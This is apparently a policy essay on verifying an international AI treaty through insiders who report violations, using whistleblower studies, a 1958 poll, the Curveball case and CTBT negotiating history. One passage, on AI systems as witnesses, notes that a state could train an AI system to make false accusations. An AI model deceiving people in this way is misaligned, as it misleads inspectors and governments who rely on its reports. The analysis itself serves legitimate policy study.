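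Harack and colleagues call the same trade-off the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examined. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work. They propose equipment that can check what chips have computed without revealing the content. Paid insiders could get around that protection, since an engineer can memorize an algorithm. An article in War on the Rocks adds that the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly, whereas some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. If that is right, a stolen algorithm could harm a state far more than a glimpse of one missile base.

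### A treaty worth 10

A rival's bounty could turn a treaty from a net gain into a net loss for a state. Suppose the treaty is worth 10 to the state, in whatever units it uses to compare gains and losses, and it loses 4 because inspections expose its secrets. The state can add one of two ways for insiders to report. With a rival's bounty, it loses another 7, because people who take the rival's money may also sell the rival algorithms, and its total loss of 11 exceeds the treaty's value. With a channel that limits what insiders disclose, it loses only another 2, for a total of 6.

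| Monitoring | Value of treaty | Cost of exposed secrets | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Inspections and a national bounty | 10 | 4 + 7 = 11 | −1 |
| Inspections and limited disclosure | 10 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 |

The state would reject the treaty if it included the bounty but accept it with limited disclosure. Inspections alone leave it with a net benefit of 6, so it could tolerate any extra channel that reduced that benefit by less than 6.

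The state's expected loss of 7 from a rival's bounty depends mainly on how likely insiders are to sell secrets other than evidence of a violation. Suppose the state loses 2 when an insider reports a violation to either the rival or the inspectorate, and 20 when an important algorithm leaks. If the bounty creates a 25 percent chance of such a leak, the expected loss is 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 7. If the chance were 10 percent, the expected loss would fall to 4 and the treaty would survive. An inspectorate with a 25 percent chance of leaking the algorithm would make the treaty fail just as a rival's bounty would.

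The example's result depends even more on the assumption that the state can avoid the bounty by staying out of the treaty. The CIA is already looking for sources in China, and a Chinese refusal to sign would not stop it. If the bounty lowered China's payoff by 7 either way, China would end up with −1 inside the treaty and −7 outside it, so joining would still be better by 6.

The reply that states already expect spying is therefore strong. A bounty can defeat a treaty only if the treaty makes the bounty more damaging. This could happen if the inspectorate's interview lists helped a rival decide whom to approach, or if the treaty stopped a government from punishing people who answered the rival's offer, as the website version of the MIRI draft might.

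### Tighter controls on Chinese AI staff

China has already made it harder for AI specialists to leave the country. The controls began at the AI company DeepSeek in early 2026, and by May companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that the restrictions had reached Alibaba and that those affected needed official approval to travel abroad. By September some executives' spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips.

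The reports give reasons for China's travel restrictions other than the CIA's recruitment campaign. Bloomberg Law describes an effort to protect Chinese technology and catch up with the United States. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that officials grew more worried after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later made Meta undo. New national rules also allow exit bans for some violations of export and technology controls. The rules took effect a week after Ellis's remarks, but *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) had described them a month before he spoke.

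These reports show that China restricts people when it fears losing what they know. None of them mentions a bounty, but a large public reward from a rival would give China another reason to impose such restrictions.

China has also reacted forcefully to actual recruitment. A CNN report carried by KEYT says the United States lost a string of spies in China from 2010 onward, during a two-year counterintelligence campaign. A CIA official still told CNN that the agency's recent videos had brought in new sources. The CIA made a similar claim to CBS News, reported in *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*, but declined to give figures. The agency has an interest in saying that its videos work. If they do, Chinese counterintelligence has made recruitment more dangerous without ending it.

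The harm tighter secrecy would do to the inspectorate depends on what evidence the inspectors rely on. Passport controls would keep the engineer from traveling to a private interview or collecting a reward abroad, whether a government or the inspectorate was paying. If a company divided a project among isolated teams, fewer people would know the purpose of a training run. Neither measure would change the number of chips a factory had sold or the amount of electricity a building used. The worst outcome for inspectors would be if a government canceled their private meetings with staff because it believed a rival was using the meetings to recruit. This is plausible, but it has not happened under an AI treaty because none exists.

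Some secrecy could help the treaty. A government planning a prohibited training run might give up if it could not trust the people it needed, and a team kept small to prevent leaks would work more slowly. But a complying government might take the same precautions to protect its algorithms, which would make it harder for the inspectorate to tell an honest state from a cheating one.

### Would China build faster?

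A bounty could speed up development by destroying a treaty that would otherwise have held. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states arm because they cannot reach a deal, so an arms race would result from the treaty's failure rather than from recruiting insiders. A government might also see a bounty as a sign that its rival was trying to steal algorithms and pull ahead, and spend more in response.

No one has shown that recruiting insiders has pushed a country toward secrecy and faster development in AI. This would be difficult to show because the United States and China already have strong reasons to hurry. Baker and colleagues observe that American and Chinese lawmakers have retreated from ambitious AI regulation, as each government tries not to fall behind. If China bought more chips in the year after an American bounty began, it might have done so anyway.

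The events after Ellis's remarks give a little evidence against the claim. The remarks raised tensions ahead of a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders, according to CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said espionage could not stop Chinese companies from innovating, but it did not announce a plan to speed up development. News of the two governments' planned dialogue on AI came fifteen days after the ministry's protest, so an open threat to spy on AI companies had not stopped the diplomacy. However, a dialogue requires far less of a state than a treaty with inspections.

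Secrecy would also make faster development harder, because researchers who cannot discuss their work with other teams will solve some problems more slowly. Bloomberg's reporting, as InternetUA summarizes it, suggests that the travel limits could force ambitious specialists to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. A government that responded to a bounty with heavy restrictions might therefore lose some of the people it needed to build faster.

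The most likely exception is a state that was already cheating. If it feared that an insider would report a training run, it might try to finish the run before inspectors arrived. Using twice as many chips would halve the time if they worked as efficiently. Someone would then have less time to expose the run, but the state would have more equipment to hide and probably more staff to trust. An inspectorate reward would create the same pressure, so this is not a reason to prefer either scheme.

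### A Chinese bounty in San Francisco

A good test of a national bounty is how its sponsor would react to the same offer from a rival. Suppose China's Ministry of State Security posted an English-language video offering $5 million to employees of American AI companies. The ministry would pay only for evidence that the United States had broken the treaty and would promise not to accept code or model weights.

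The US government's recent behavior suggests that it would not see a Chinese bounty for American insiders as helping verification. In June 2026 the FBI disabled 13 websites that Chinese intelligence had allegedly used to obtain sensitive information from Americans with security clearances (The Star, *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials*, 2026). That month the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that China was searching job sites for people with access to secrets (Bellamy, *China is using recruitment sites to buy top secret information*, 2026).

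American officials are especially worried about AI espionage. In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). American intelligence has warned that China was using its government, private companies and citizens to obtain AI and chip technology, partly through hacking and sexual entrapment (Korea Daily, 2026, *China AI Espionage*). Companies are worried too, and OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from American intelligence to protect themselves against foreign governments (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

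Some of this concern is about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) covers a warning from three American agencies about this practice. A company can do it from abroad without recruiting an insider. But officials who already believe that China is copying American models would be unlikely to trust a Chinese promise to buy only evidence of treaty violations.

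The United States would probably try to take down the video, warn AI companies and investigate anyone who replied. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A court might not accept that the address of an illegal data center was a trade secret, but the FBI would still want to know what else an employee had told Chinese intelligence. The employer would probably end the employee's access before the FBI found out.

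American officials could argue that the two offers are not equivalent, because an employee in San Francisco who discovered a violation could go to a newspaper or a member of Congress, while the engineer in China has no comparable choice. Coe and Vaynman likewise expect inspections to threaten a country less if it has a free press, since outsiders already know more about it. The argument is reasonable for an ordinary commercial data center but much weaker for a classified military project, because American law also punishes people who reveal classified information to reporters.

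China would have little reason to distinguish an American bounty for reporting treaty violations from payment for espionage. If the United States prosecuted an OpenAI employee for accepting a similar bounty from China, it could not credibly ask China to protect a DeepSeek employee who had accepted the American one.

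## Whether insiders would report, and whether their reports could be believed

A national bounty or an inspectorate reward would work only if at least one insider came forward and someone with the power to act believed the report. No AI treaty exists, so nobody has measured how often insiders would report violations of one. The evidence comes from whistleblowers in other fields, a 1958 opinion poll about nuclear weapons, and an Iraqi asylum seeker whose fabricated claims reached the UN Security Council.

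### The chance that anyone reports

Suppose that n people know about a violation and that each has the same probability p of reporting it within a year, whatever the others do. The chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that any one insider reports, is 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one report is 78 percent with 300 insiders and 14 percent with 30. It would be 76 percent for a project with as many people as OpenAI credited for GPT-4 (287), and above 99 percent for one with as many as Google DeepMind credited for Gemini (1,254). But these counts, collected by Baker and colleagues, are for models that first appeared in 2023, and neither company was trying to hide its project.

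A state that wanted secrecy would use fewer people, and a reward might not be enough to make up the difference. With 30 insiders, each would need a 4.9 percent yearly chance of reporting, almost ten times as high, to bring the chance of at least one report back to 78 percent. A short violation is also harder to catch. If reports were equally likely at any time of year, 300 insiders would have only a 12 percent chance of exposing a month-long training run before it finished, and 30 would have about a 1 percent chance.

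The formula assumes that insiders decide separately, which is unlikely in a secret program. The same counterintelligence service would watch all of them, and news of one arrest would frighten everyone. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that security is so tight that nobody dares to report, and a 50 percent chance that it is loose and each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 0.5 percent, but the chance of at least one report from 300 people falls from 78 to 48 percent, and adding more people could never raise it above 50 percent. With 30 people, it falls only from 14 to 13 percent.

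Insiders may also wait for one another, since each person in a large team can hope that a colleague will take the risk. Rewarding only the first person to report would give them a reason not to wait, though it might also encourage some to report before they were sure.

Many people on a project may not know that it breaks the treaty. Melman noted in 1958 that American factory workers often made parts without knowing their final use, sometimes because managers withheld that information. A programmer who speeds up training code may likewise never learn how many chips will run it. The n in the calculation should therefore include only people who know enough to recognize a violation.

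### Fewer witnesses as AI does more of the research

Automation could reduce that number further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much research the company's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could do unaided. Of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen 2026) reports that the agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at complex coding, where they failed 75 percent of the time.

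For a treaty, the most important effect of agents taking over AI development jobs may be the loss of well-informed witnesses, since someone who watches a training run knows roughly how large it is and when it will end. OpenAI's figures do not show how many jobs its agents have replaced, and the company says humans are still central to AI development. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A state could copy those systems easily, and inspectors would find them harder to detect than human researchers.

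Baker and colleagues expect that a project would still need leaders, people to build and maintain its data centers, and perhaps staff to oversee the AI systems. An engineer who repairs cooling systems would therefore become a more important witness, although she might know less about the computation than a researcher.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that a treaty could require developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove this behavior from its own systems, but one of the people it needed for the job might report it. Reports from AI systems could also be hard to believe, because a state could train a system to make false accusations. Using AI systems in place of human witnesses is so far an untested idea.

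### Thirty whistleblowers

The 0.5 percent figure is an assumption, and it is hard to replace with a measured rate because research on whistleblowers mostly covers people who did report. Szilard's planted violations could measure the rate directly, but no state has tried them. The closest study for AI is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, who also led the RAND paper. They drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each, using interviews and news reports, and left a question open when the evidence was unclear.

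The study found a moral motive in at least 26 cases, or 87 percent. At least ten people had a grudge, and money played a part in eight cases, or 27 percent. Only Harry Markopolos might have acted for money alone. He reported the investment manager Bernard Madoff's fraud from outside Madoff's firm.

More than a quarter of insiders might respond to a reward. Only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them, so most had no reward to consider. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report. They also cite a study of 26 people who had reported drug companies under an American law that entitled them to 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. Those people still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether payment weakens such motives.

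The National Whistleblower Center's *Seminal Report on the Efficacy of Whistleblower Awards Holds Promise* (2024) summarizes research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. RUSI concluded that American and Canadian reward programs had increased the number and quality of reports. The center is not neutral, because it campaigns for such programs and its chairman consulted on the research. The programs also deal with financial crime, where the government usually wants to catch the offender.

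The size of the reward would matter more to some insiders than to others. Beri and Baker recommend that AI whistleblowers receive a larger share of any fine than the SEC pays, partly because they may give up lucrative careers. They cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2025 that Meta had offered several of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. A $5 million reward would mean little to someone with such an offer, but it could be many years' pay for a maintenance engineer.

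At least 57 percent of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases suffered retaliation, and four, or 13 percent, received death threats. One was Christoph Meili, a guard at a Swiss bank who in 1997 saved Holocaust-era records from the shredder. The Swiss authorities investigated him for breaking bank secrecy, and he moved to the United States. At least 12 of the 30 whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act on their reports. That doubt would be reasonable under an AI treaty whose council could block an inspection.

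Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people who reported successfully and became well known, and that 73 percent of the cases took place in the United States. Only four people sought anonymity, but someone who stayed anonymous was unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. With only thirty cases, sampling error would put the share influenced by money anywhere from about 14 to 44 percent, even if the lists represented whistleblowers perfectly.

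The sample shows that some people report secret government work. Intelligence was the most common industry, with a fifth of the cases. But the sample cannot show how many intelligence staff saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, and most of those who reported lived in countries with a free press.

### What people told pollsters in 1958

A poll can ask people whether they would report a violation, even if they have never had one to report. The sociologist William Evan organized such a poll in six countries in March 1958 for Melman's book on disarmament inspection. Interviewers asked people whether they favored a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons and missiles. They also asked whether people would tell a worldwide inspection organization if they knew that someone in their country was secretly making forbidden weapons.

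| Country | People interviewed | Favored a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 80% | 83% |

Across the six countries, 84 percent of scientists and engineers, whose knowledge would be most useful, said they would report, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. Rotblat concluded that scientists and engineers were the key group for this kind of verification. But Evan's poll included only 51 of them, which leaves a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. He also combined the six countries, so part of the difference could reflect where the 51 lived.

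In every country, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report. Something similar may apply to AI. Scher and colleagues argue that people working on a secret AI project may fear what it could lead to, and that protection would make it easier for them to act on that fear.

Answering a pollster is much easier than reporting a government. The question referred to "someone", which could have meant a criminal gang, and it did not mention prison or the loss of a job. Evan warned that people may not feel strongly about unfamiliar, hypothetical proposals. Melman replied that there would be massive support even if only half of those who said yes acted on it, but that half is a guess, and the true share could be far smaller. The poll is better evidence that many people found reporting to an international body acceptable than of how many would do it. Evan could not poll people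 in the Soviet Union, where the question would have been most useful.

### Treason or a legal duty

An insider might see taking a reward from an international organization differently from taking one from a rival government. Evan asked about reporting to an international organization, so his results support an inspectorate reward more than a national bounty. He also put his questions to small groups from two New York organizations. Among members of the Federation of American Scientists, which favored international control of atomic weapons, 84 percent said they would report. Among members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organization, 59 percent said so. It seems very unlikely that as many Legionnaires would have offered the same information to the Soviet government.

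The American answers suggest that a law would encourage reporting. Seventy percent supported setting up the inspection organization, but 80 percent said they would report to it, so some seemed willing to use a system they did not support. Many who opposed the organization said that the Russians could not be trusted, while people who would report often talked about obeying the law. One said, "If it's a law, it's a citizen's duty to report."

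Rotblat hoped a legal duty would remove the stigma of treason, because an insider would be obeying her country's own law. He noted how governments had treated people who put other loyalties first, such as Mordechai Vanunu, the Israeli technician who revealed his country's nuclear weapons program to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and Israel convicted him of treason even though he had not gone to an enemy government. He spent 18 years in prison. An engineer who reported to an inspectorate without clear legal protection could face the same charge.

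A duty to report might, however, make someone who had kept quiet for a year more afraid to come forward, because she would have broken the law too. The law would also need to cover secret state projects explicitly, since an official could otherwise argue that secrecy rules took precedence. Even a well-written law would not reassure an engineer who expected her government to ignore it.

A rival's bounty may attract people with grudges or debts, for whom loyalty matters less, but discourage people with moral motives. An engineer who fears an AI race might not want to help either side win it. Under the paper version of the MIRI draft, she would also know that her report could lead to an attack on a building where her colleagues worked. The inspectorate would let her expose the violation without siding with the rival.

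Lockhart concluded in her RUSI study that Britain would have to change its view of whistleblowing before rewards could work. According to the National Whistleblower Center, she wanted people to see it less as altruism and more as "the provision of an intelligence service." That view might help a British fraud office, but under an AI treaty a target state would describe a rival's bounty in the same terms, and many of its insiders would probably agree.

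But a rival government can protect an engineer and her family, and she may trust it to act on her report. These advantages could matter more than its reputation. The 30 whistleblowers often went to someone inside their organization first, but at least 83 percent made their last report to outsiders. An engineer might similarly start with the inspectorate and turn to a rival government only if nothing happened. The inspectorate would have to answer her quickly to prevent this, perhaps through the routine visits that Baker and colleagues propose.

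### How much a tip should change minds

Rotblat thought that rewards might encourage false reports and that duty was a better motive. He also worried about deliberate hoaxes. Too many false reports could overwhelm the inspectorate, and a government planning a violation might send some itself to discredit the system before anyone reported the real violation.

The harm depends on how often false reports occur when states are complying. Suppose that 5 percent of states are breaking the treaty in a given year, and that each violation has a 78 percent chance of producing a tip, as with the 300 insiders. In 1,000 such cases, there would be 50 violations and 39 tips about them. The other 950 would produce some false tips:

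- If false tips occur in 20 percent of them, there are 190 false tips and 39 true ones. The probability that a tip is true is 39/229, or about 17 percent.
- If false tips occur in 2 percent of them, there are 19 false tips and 39 true ones. The probability is 39/58, or about 67 percent.

In the first case, about five of every six inspections would find nothing. A report would still more than triple the probability of a violation. That could justify a closer look at satellite images, but hardly an accusation. In the second case, a challenge inspection would be easy to defend.

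Both tips and silence are weaker evidence about smaller projects. If only 30 people know about each violation, and false tips can also occur in states that are cheating, a tip raises the probability of a violation from 5 percent to only about 8 percent at the higher rate of false tips and 29 percent at the lower one. With few false tips, a year without a report would lower the probability from 5 percent to about 1 percent if there were 300 insiders, but only to about 4 percent if there were 30.

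No one knows what share of tips would be false under an AI treaty. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. The people who received no award were not necessarily lying. Some may have misunderstood the law or reported something the agency already knew, and awards often come years after a tip. But the volume of tips shows how much sorting a reward office might have to do. Critics say that only 30 to 50 people do this work at the SEC, which would give each of them about 500 or more tips a year.

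Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance unless the authorities punish the accused because of them. A company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. The same applies to states, with higher stakes. A complying government that lost a deposit or was attacked over an invented data center would have gained nothing by keeping the treaty.

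### Curveball

The best-known recent false report about forbidden weapons came from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who arrived in Germany in 1999 and sought asylum. He told the German foreign intelligence service that Iraq had built laboratories on trucks to make biological weapons. The Germans gave him the code name Curveball and passed summaries of his interviews to the American Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about a hundred reports based on them. The Germans did not let American intelligence officers question him.

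On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that an Iraqi engineer had supervised a mobile weapons laboratory and seen an accident there. Powell said other sources supported the account. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled one of them a fabricator the year before, but its warning had not reached the people preparing the speech. After the invasion, American investigators found no mobile weapons laboratories, and in 2004 the CIA withdrew the reports based on the engineer, who was code-named Curveball. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

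No government had advertised a cash reward, but Germany let him stay and supported him while he talked. He later said he also wanted Western governments to act against his own government. A reward for reporting AI violations could attract people with similar motives. An exile who hated the Chinese government might describe a secret data center, hoping to provoke sanctions, and the asylum promised to the engineer would give others a reason to invent one.

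The Curveball case is better evidence of how governments handle sources than of how often sources lie. His story persuaded officials partly because it fitted what they already believed. They were also too far removed from him to see the doubts about him, including those of some of the Germans who dealt with him. A reward office that interviewed its own sources would avoid some of these problems, but its staff could still be too eager to believe a report that justified their work.

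### Three safeguards against invention

Paying only after confirmation would deter people from inventing reports for cash. If the office paid before confirmation, someone with a 2 percent chance of fooling it would gain an average of $100,000 from a $5 million reward. If inspectors had to find the chips first, the chance would be close to zero unless the person had planted them. The rule would have done little to stop Curveball, however, because asylum cannot wait for confirmation if the person is in danger, and someone who wants to harm a government gets what he wants when others believe him. A treaty could protect people according to the danger they face and make only the payment depend on their evidence.

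Evidence that an inspector can check is a better safeguard because it works whatever the informant's motive. Curveball described a site near Baghdad where trucks drove in and out of a warehouse. UN inspectors went there three days after Powell's speech and found no doors suitable for trucks and a solid wall around most of the building. Vanunu, by contrast, brought dozens of photographs from inside a nuclear plant, and the newspaper had nuclear experts question him before it published his story.

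Photographs would prove less today, since anyone can use AI to make a convincing picture of a server hall. An engineer could provide evidence that is harder to invent, such as the serial numbers of chips that the treaty's records list at another site. Investigators could also check a reported location against satellite images. Suppose the images would show an unexplained power supply at 90 percent of real hidden sites but at only 10 percent of buildings named in false reports. Finding one would raise the probability of a violation from 17 to about 65 percent, almost as much as cutting the rate of false tips from 20 to 2 percent. Insiders could provide serial numbers and locations even under limited disclosure, because neither reveals a model's weights.

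Rotblat suggested penalties for deliberately false reports, but these are the most dangerous of the safeguards for honest insiders. If a state moved its chips before the inspectors arrived, a true report would look false, and the government would have legal grounds to punish whoever made it. An engineer who had misunderstood a lawful training run would also be at risk. Penalties should therefore require proof that the person invented the evidence, and the accused state should not judge the case. Penalties would not reach anonymous reporters or most people abroad, so the inspectorate would have to rely mainly on refusing payment and keeping a record of unreliable sources.

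### What governments keep to themselves

A government that paid for a true report might still be unable to convince others. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma". A state may want to expose another state's violation but fear that releasing the evidence will reveal how it was obtained. If the state withholds the evidence, other governments have little reason to believe the accusation, especially if the accused is a rival.

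Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organization can help if it can keep secrets. It can examine sensitive evidence in private, use it to guide its own investigation and report what it finds. They found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after the agency improved its protection of such material. Other changes could have contributed, since the discovery of Iraq's nuclear program in 1991 also made governments more worried about hidden sites. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that states with good intelligence can influence the organization by choosing what to give it.

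Their work concerns nuclear weapons and other fields rather than AI, but a government running a national bounty would face a similar problem. If Brazil had only an American accusation against China to go on, it might wonder whether the bounty had influenced the informant's story or whether Washington had left out contrary evidence. Suppose Brazil thought there was a 20 percent chance that the United States would make such an accusation when China was complying, but only a 2 percent chance that the inspectorate would. By the earlier arithmetic, the same engineer's report would put Brazil's estimate of the chance that China was violating the treaty at 17 percent if it came from Washington and 67 percent if it came from the inspectorate. These percentages are invented, but Brazil's memory of Powell's speech would make an American accusation harder to believe.

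The inspectorate could be right more often if it accepted reports that governments had bought, provided that it treated them as leads. It would need to know whether reports from two governments came from the same person. Otherwise, if the engineer, or someone pretending to be her, sold one story to both Washington and London, the inspectorate might count it as two independent reports. Governments could give each source a code that only the inspectorate could compare, but an intelligence service would have to trust the inspectorate a great deal to agree to this.

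## Whether states would accept either arrangement

A government could accept paid reporting in three senses. It tolerates a rival's bounty if it stays in the treaty while its own engineers can claim the money, even if it arrests everyone who does. It consents to an inspectorate's rewards if it agrees that people on its territory may report to the inspectorate and be paid. It could also change its laws so that reporting is not a crime. Without that change, an engineer could go to prison for a report even though her government had approved the reward.

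No government has publicly taken a position on paying AI insiders to report treaty violations. The closest evidence comes from the negotiations over the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. Diplomats argued until almost the end of the talks over whether information from spies could justify an inspection.

### Satellites inside the bargain, spies outside it

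In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification. The Iranian lawyer Fateme Fazel explains that this was the first arms control treaty to use the term, in *A Collection of Fellowship Research Papers* (2024) from the CTBTO, the organization preparing to verify the nuclear test ban. Neither that treaty nor the missile treaties that followed defined the term clearly. The vagueness let both governments keep their methods secret, though most people took the term to mean satellites.

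A satellite can photograph a missile base without persuading anyone to break the law. The arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union did not cover spies, and both governments went on recruiting them and punishing those they caught. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, sold weapons secrets to the CIA, and the Soviet Union executed him in 1986. The treaty survived his recruitment, though it gave him no protection.

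A national bounty could coexist with an AI treaty on similar terms. The United States would keep looking for sources in China, China would keep arresting them, and neither would call the other's conduct a violation. States would accept this arrangement most easily because it requires no new promises, but it would give the engineer no more protection than Tolkachev had.

### The test-ban dispute over human intelligence

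The test-ban treaty would let any member request an inspection of another, so its negotiators had to decide what evidence could support a request. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the talks, describes how widely the main governments disagreed.

The United States wanted states to be able to use any kind of information. It often cited Iraq, whose advanced nuclear program was discovered only in 1991, as proof that nobody should rely on international monitoring alone. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national technical means entirely, and both said they had been victims of false American intelligence. In 1993, for example, the United States had accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and a search found none. Russia would accept the kinds of data that the treaty's own monitoring stations collected, but it wanted to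 exclude intercepted communications and human intelligence, which it regarded as espionage.

An insider's report would have been among the most disputed kinds of evidence. *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), published soon after the talks by ACRONYM, the disarmament institute that Johnson co-founded, groups "whistleblowers, leaks and spies" together as human and illegal sources. It notes that such sources might point to a suspicious area but might not be available for others to question. The account does not attribute this grouping to any delegation, so it does not show that governments objected to whistleblowers as strongly as to spies. But it does suggest that diplomats might not have distinguished someone who volunteered information from a recruited agent.

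Several countries proposed compromises. France proposed letting states use national information but giving it a different weight. Under Australia's draft, an inspection based on the international monitoring system would go ahead unless two-thirds of the treaty's Executive Council voted against it, while a request based only on national information would need two-thirds in favor. South Africa wanted the treaty organization to evaluate the information governments submitted.

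The United States rejected these ideas and called the issue a "treaty breaker". According to ACRONYM, American officials worried about the Senate, which would have to approve the treaty. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were expected to declare the treaty unverifiable if they lacked clear permission to use their own information.

In June 1996 the chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed allowing national technical means if states used them consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law". This wording satisfied both the United States and Russia, perhaps because each could read it differently. In her 2009 history, Johnson writes that the phrase was understood to exclude espionage, but the 1997 account attributes that understanding only to the Russians. The phrase does not mention spying, and international law has no settled rule on persuading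 another country's citizens to reveal state secrets.

In the test-ban talks, China conceded on national technical means and then focused on the vote needed to approve an inspection. It wanted two-thirds of the 51-member council, or 34 votes, while the United States would accept no more than a simple majority of 26. They settled on 30 that August, after China said it could not sign otherwise. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary from a Stanford University research center, lists potential abuse of inspections as one of two issues on which China held firm late in the talks.

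### What Article IV allows

Article IV of the final text, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), requires verification to rest on objective information, fully respect states' sovereignty and be no more intrusive than it must be to remain effective. States may use national technical means only in ways that respect sovereignty. All members have an equal right to verify and an equal duty to accept verification, whatever their wealth or technical ability. They may also protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

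A request for an inspection must be based on data from the international monitoring system, "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or both. A statement from a worker at a test site would probably not qualify. But Fazel points out that a state can use information from any source, including an intelligence service, to ask another state for an explanation, which that state must give within 48 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter can go to the Executive Council, which can recommend sanctions. An informant could also tell a government where to point its satellites, and the images could support a request for an inspection.

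A rule accepting only technical evidence would hamper AI inspectors more than it does test-ban inspectors. The test-ban negotiators planned 321 monitoring stations to detect explosions and sample the air, so human sources would only be a supplement. No comparable network can detect a training run from another country. Under such a rule, an engineer's report could not lead to an inspection until someone had matched it with chip records or satellite images.

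### China's declaration of 1996

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and attached a declaration, which appears in the French edition of the UN treaty record, *Traité d'interdiction complète des essais nucléaires*. China said it supported verification that follows the treaty's provisions but firmly opposed abusing verification rights, in particular through espionage or human intelligence, to infringe its sovereignty and harm its legitimate security interests in violation of universally accepted principles of international law.

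Iran's declaration is stricter than China's, saying that nobody should interpret national technical means to include information from espionage or human intelligence. China's objects to abuse and gives espionage and human intelligence as examples. China could therefore accept an inspectorate reward without contradicting its declaration, since a reward it had agreed to would not infringe its sovereignty. It could hardly make that argument for an American bounty. This is an inference from wording about nuclear tests, and China may want stricter language for AI.

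The declaration probably has more political than legal weight, because the treaty does not permit reservations to its articles. These rules are also untested, because the treaty is not in force. The United Nations record lists the United States, China, Russia and Iran among the states that have signed but are not parties. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, even though American negotiators, largely with the Senate in mind, had won the right to use national information.

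China has since found international evidence useful. In February 2026, after the United States accused it of conducting a nuclear test in June 2020, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs cited a statement by the head of the test-ban organization that its monitoring system had detected no such event. This did not settle the matter, because the system can miss very small explosions, but it let China answer an American accusation with a finding from a body in which both countries participated. An AI inspectorate could offer China the same benefit if its inspectors had enough access to clear a state as well as accuse it.

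### Laws an insider would break

The U.S. Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for willfully giving national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it. If the recipient is a foreign government and the person meant to help it or harm the United States, the sentence can be life or, in some cases, death. The act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Intelligence employees can take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees in Congress, but no comparable law lets them take those concerns to an international inspectorate.

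An employee of a private AI company has somewhat more protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, she may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. Congress could add the inspectorate to that list with a short amendment, but would find it much harder to let people with security clearances decide for themselves to give classified information to foreigners.

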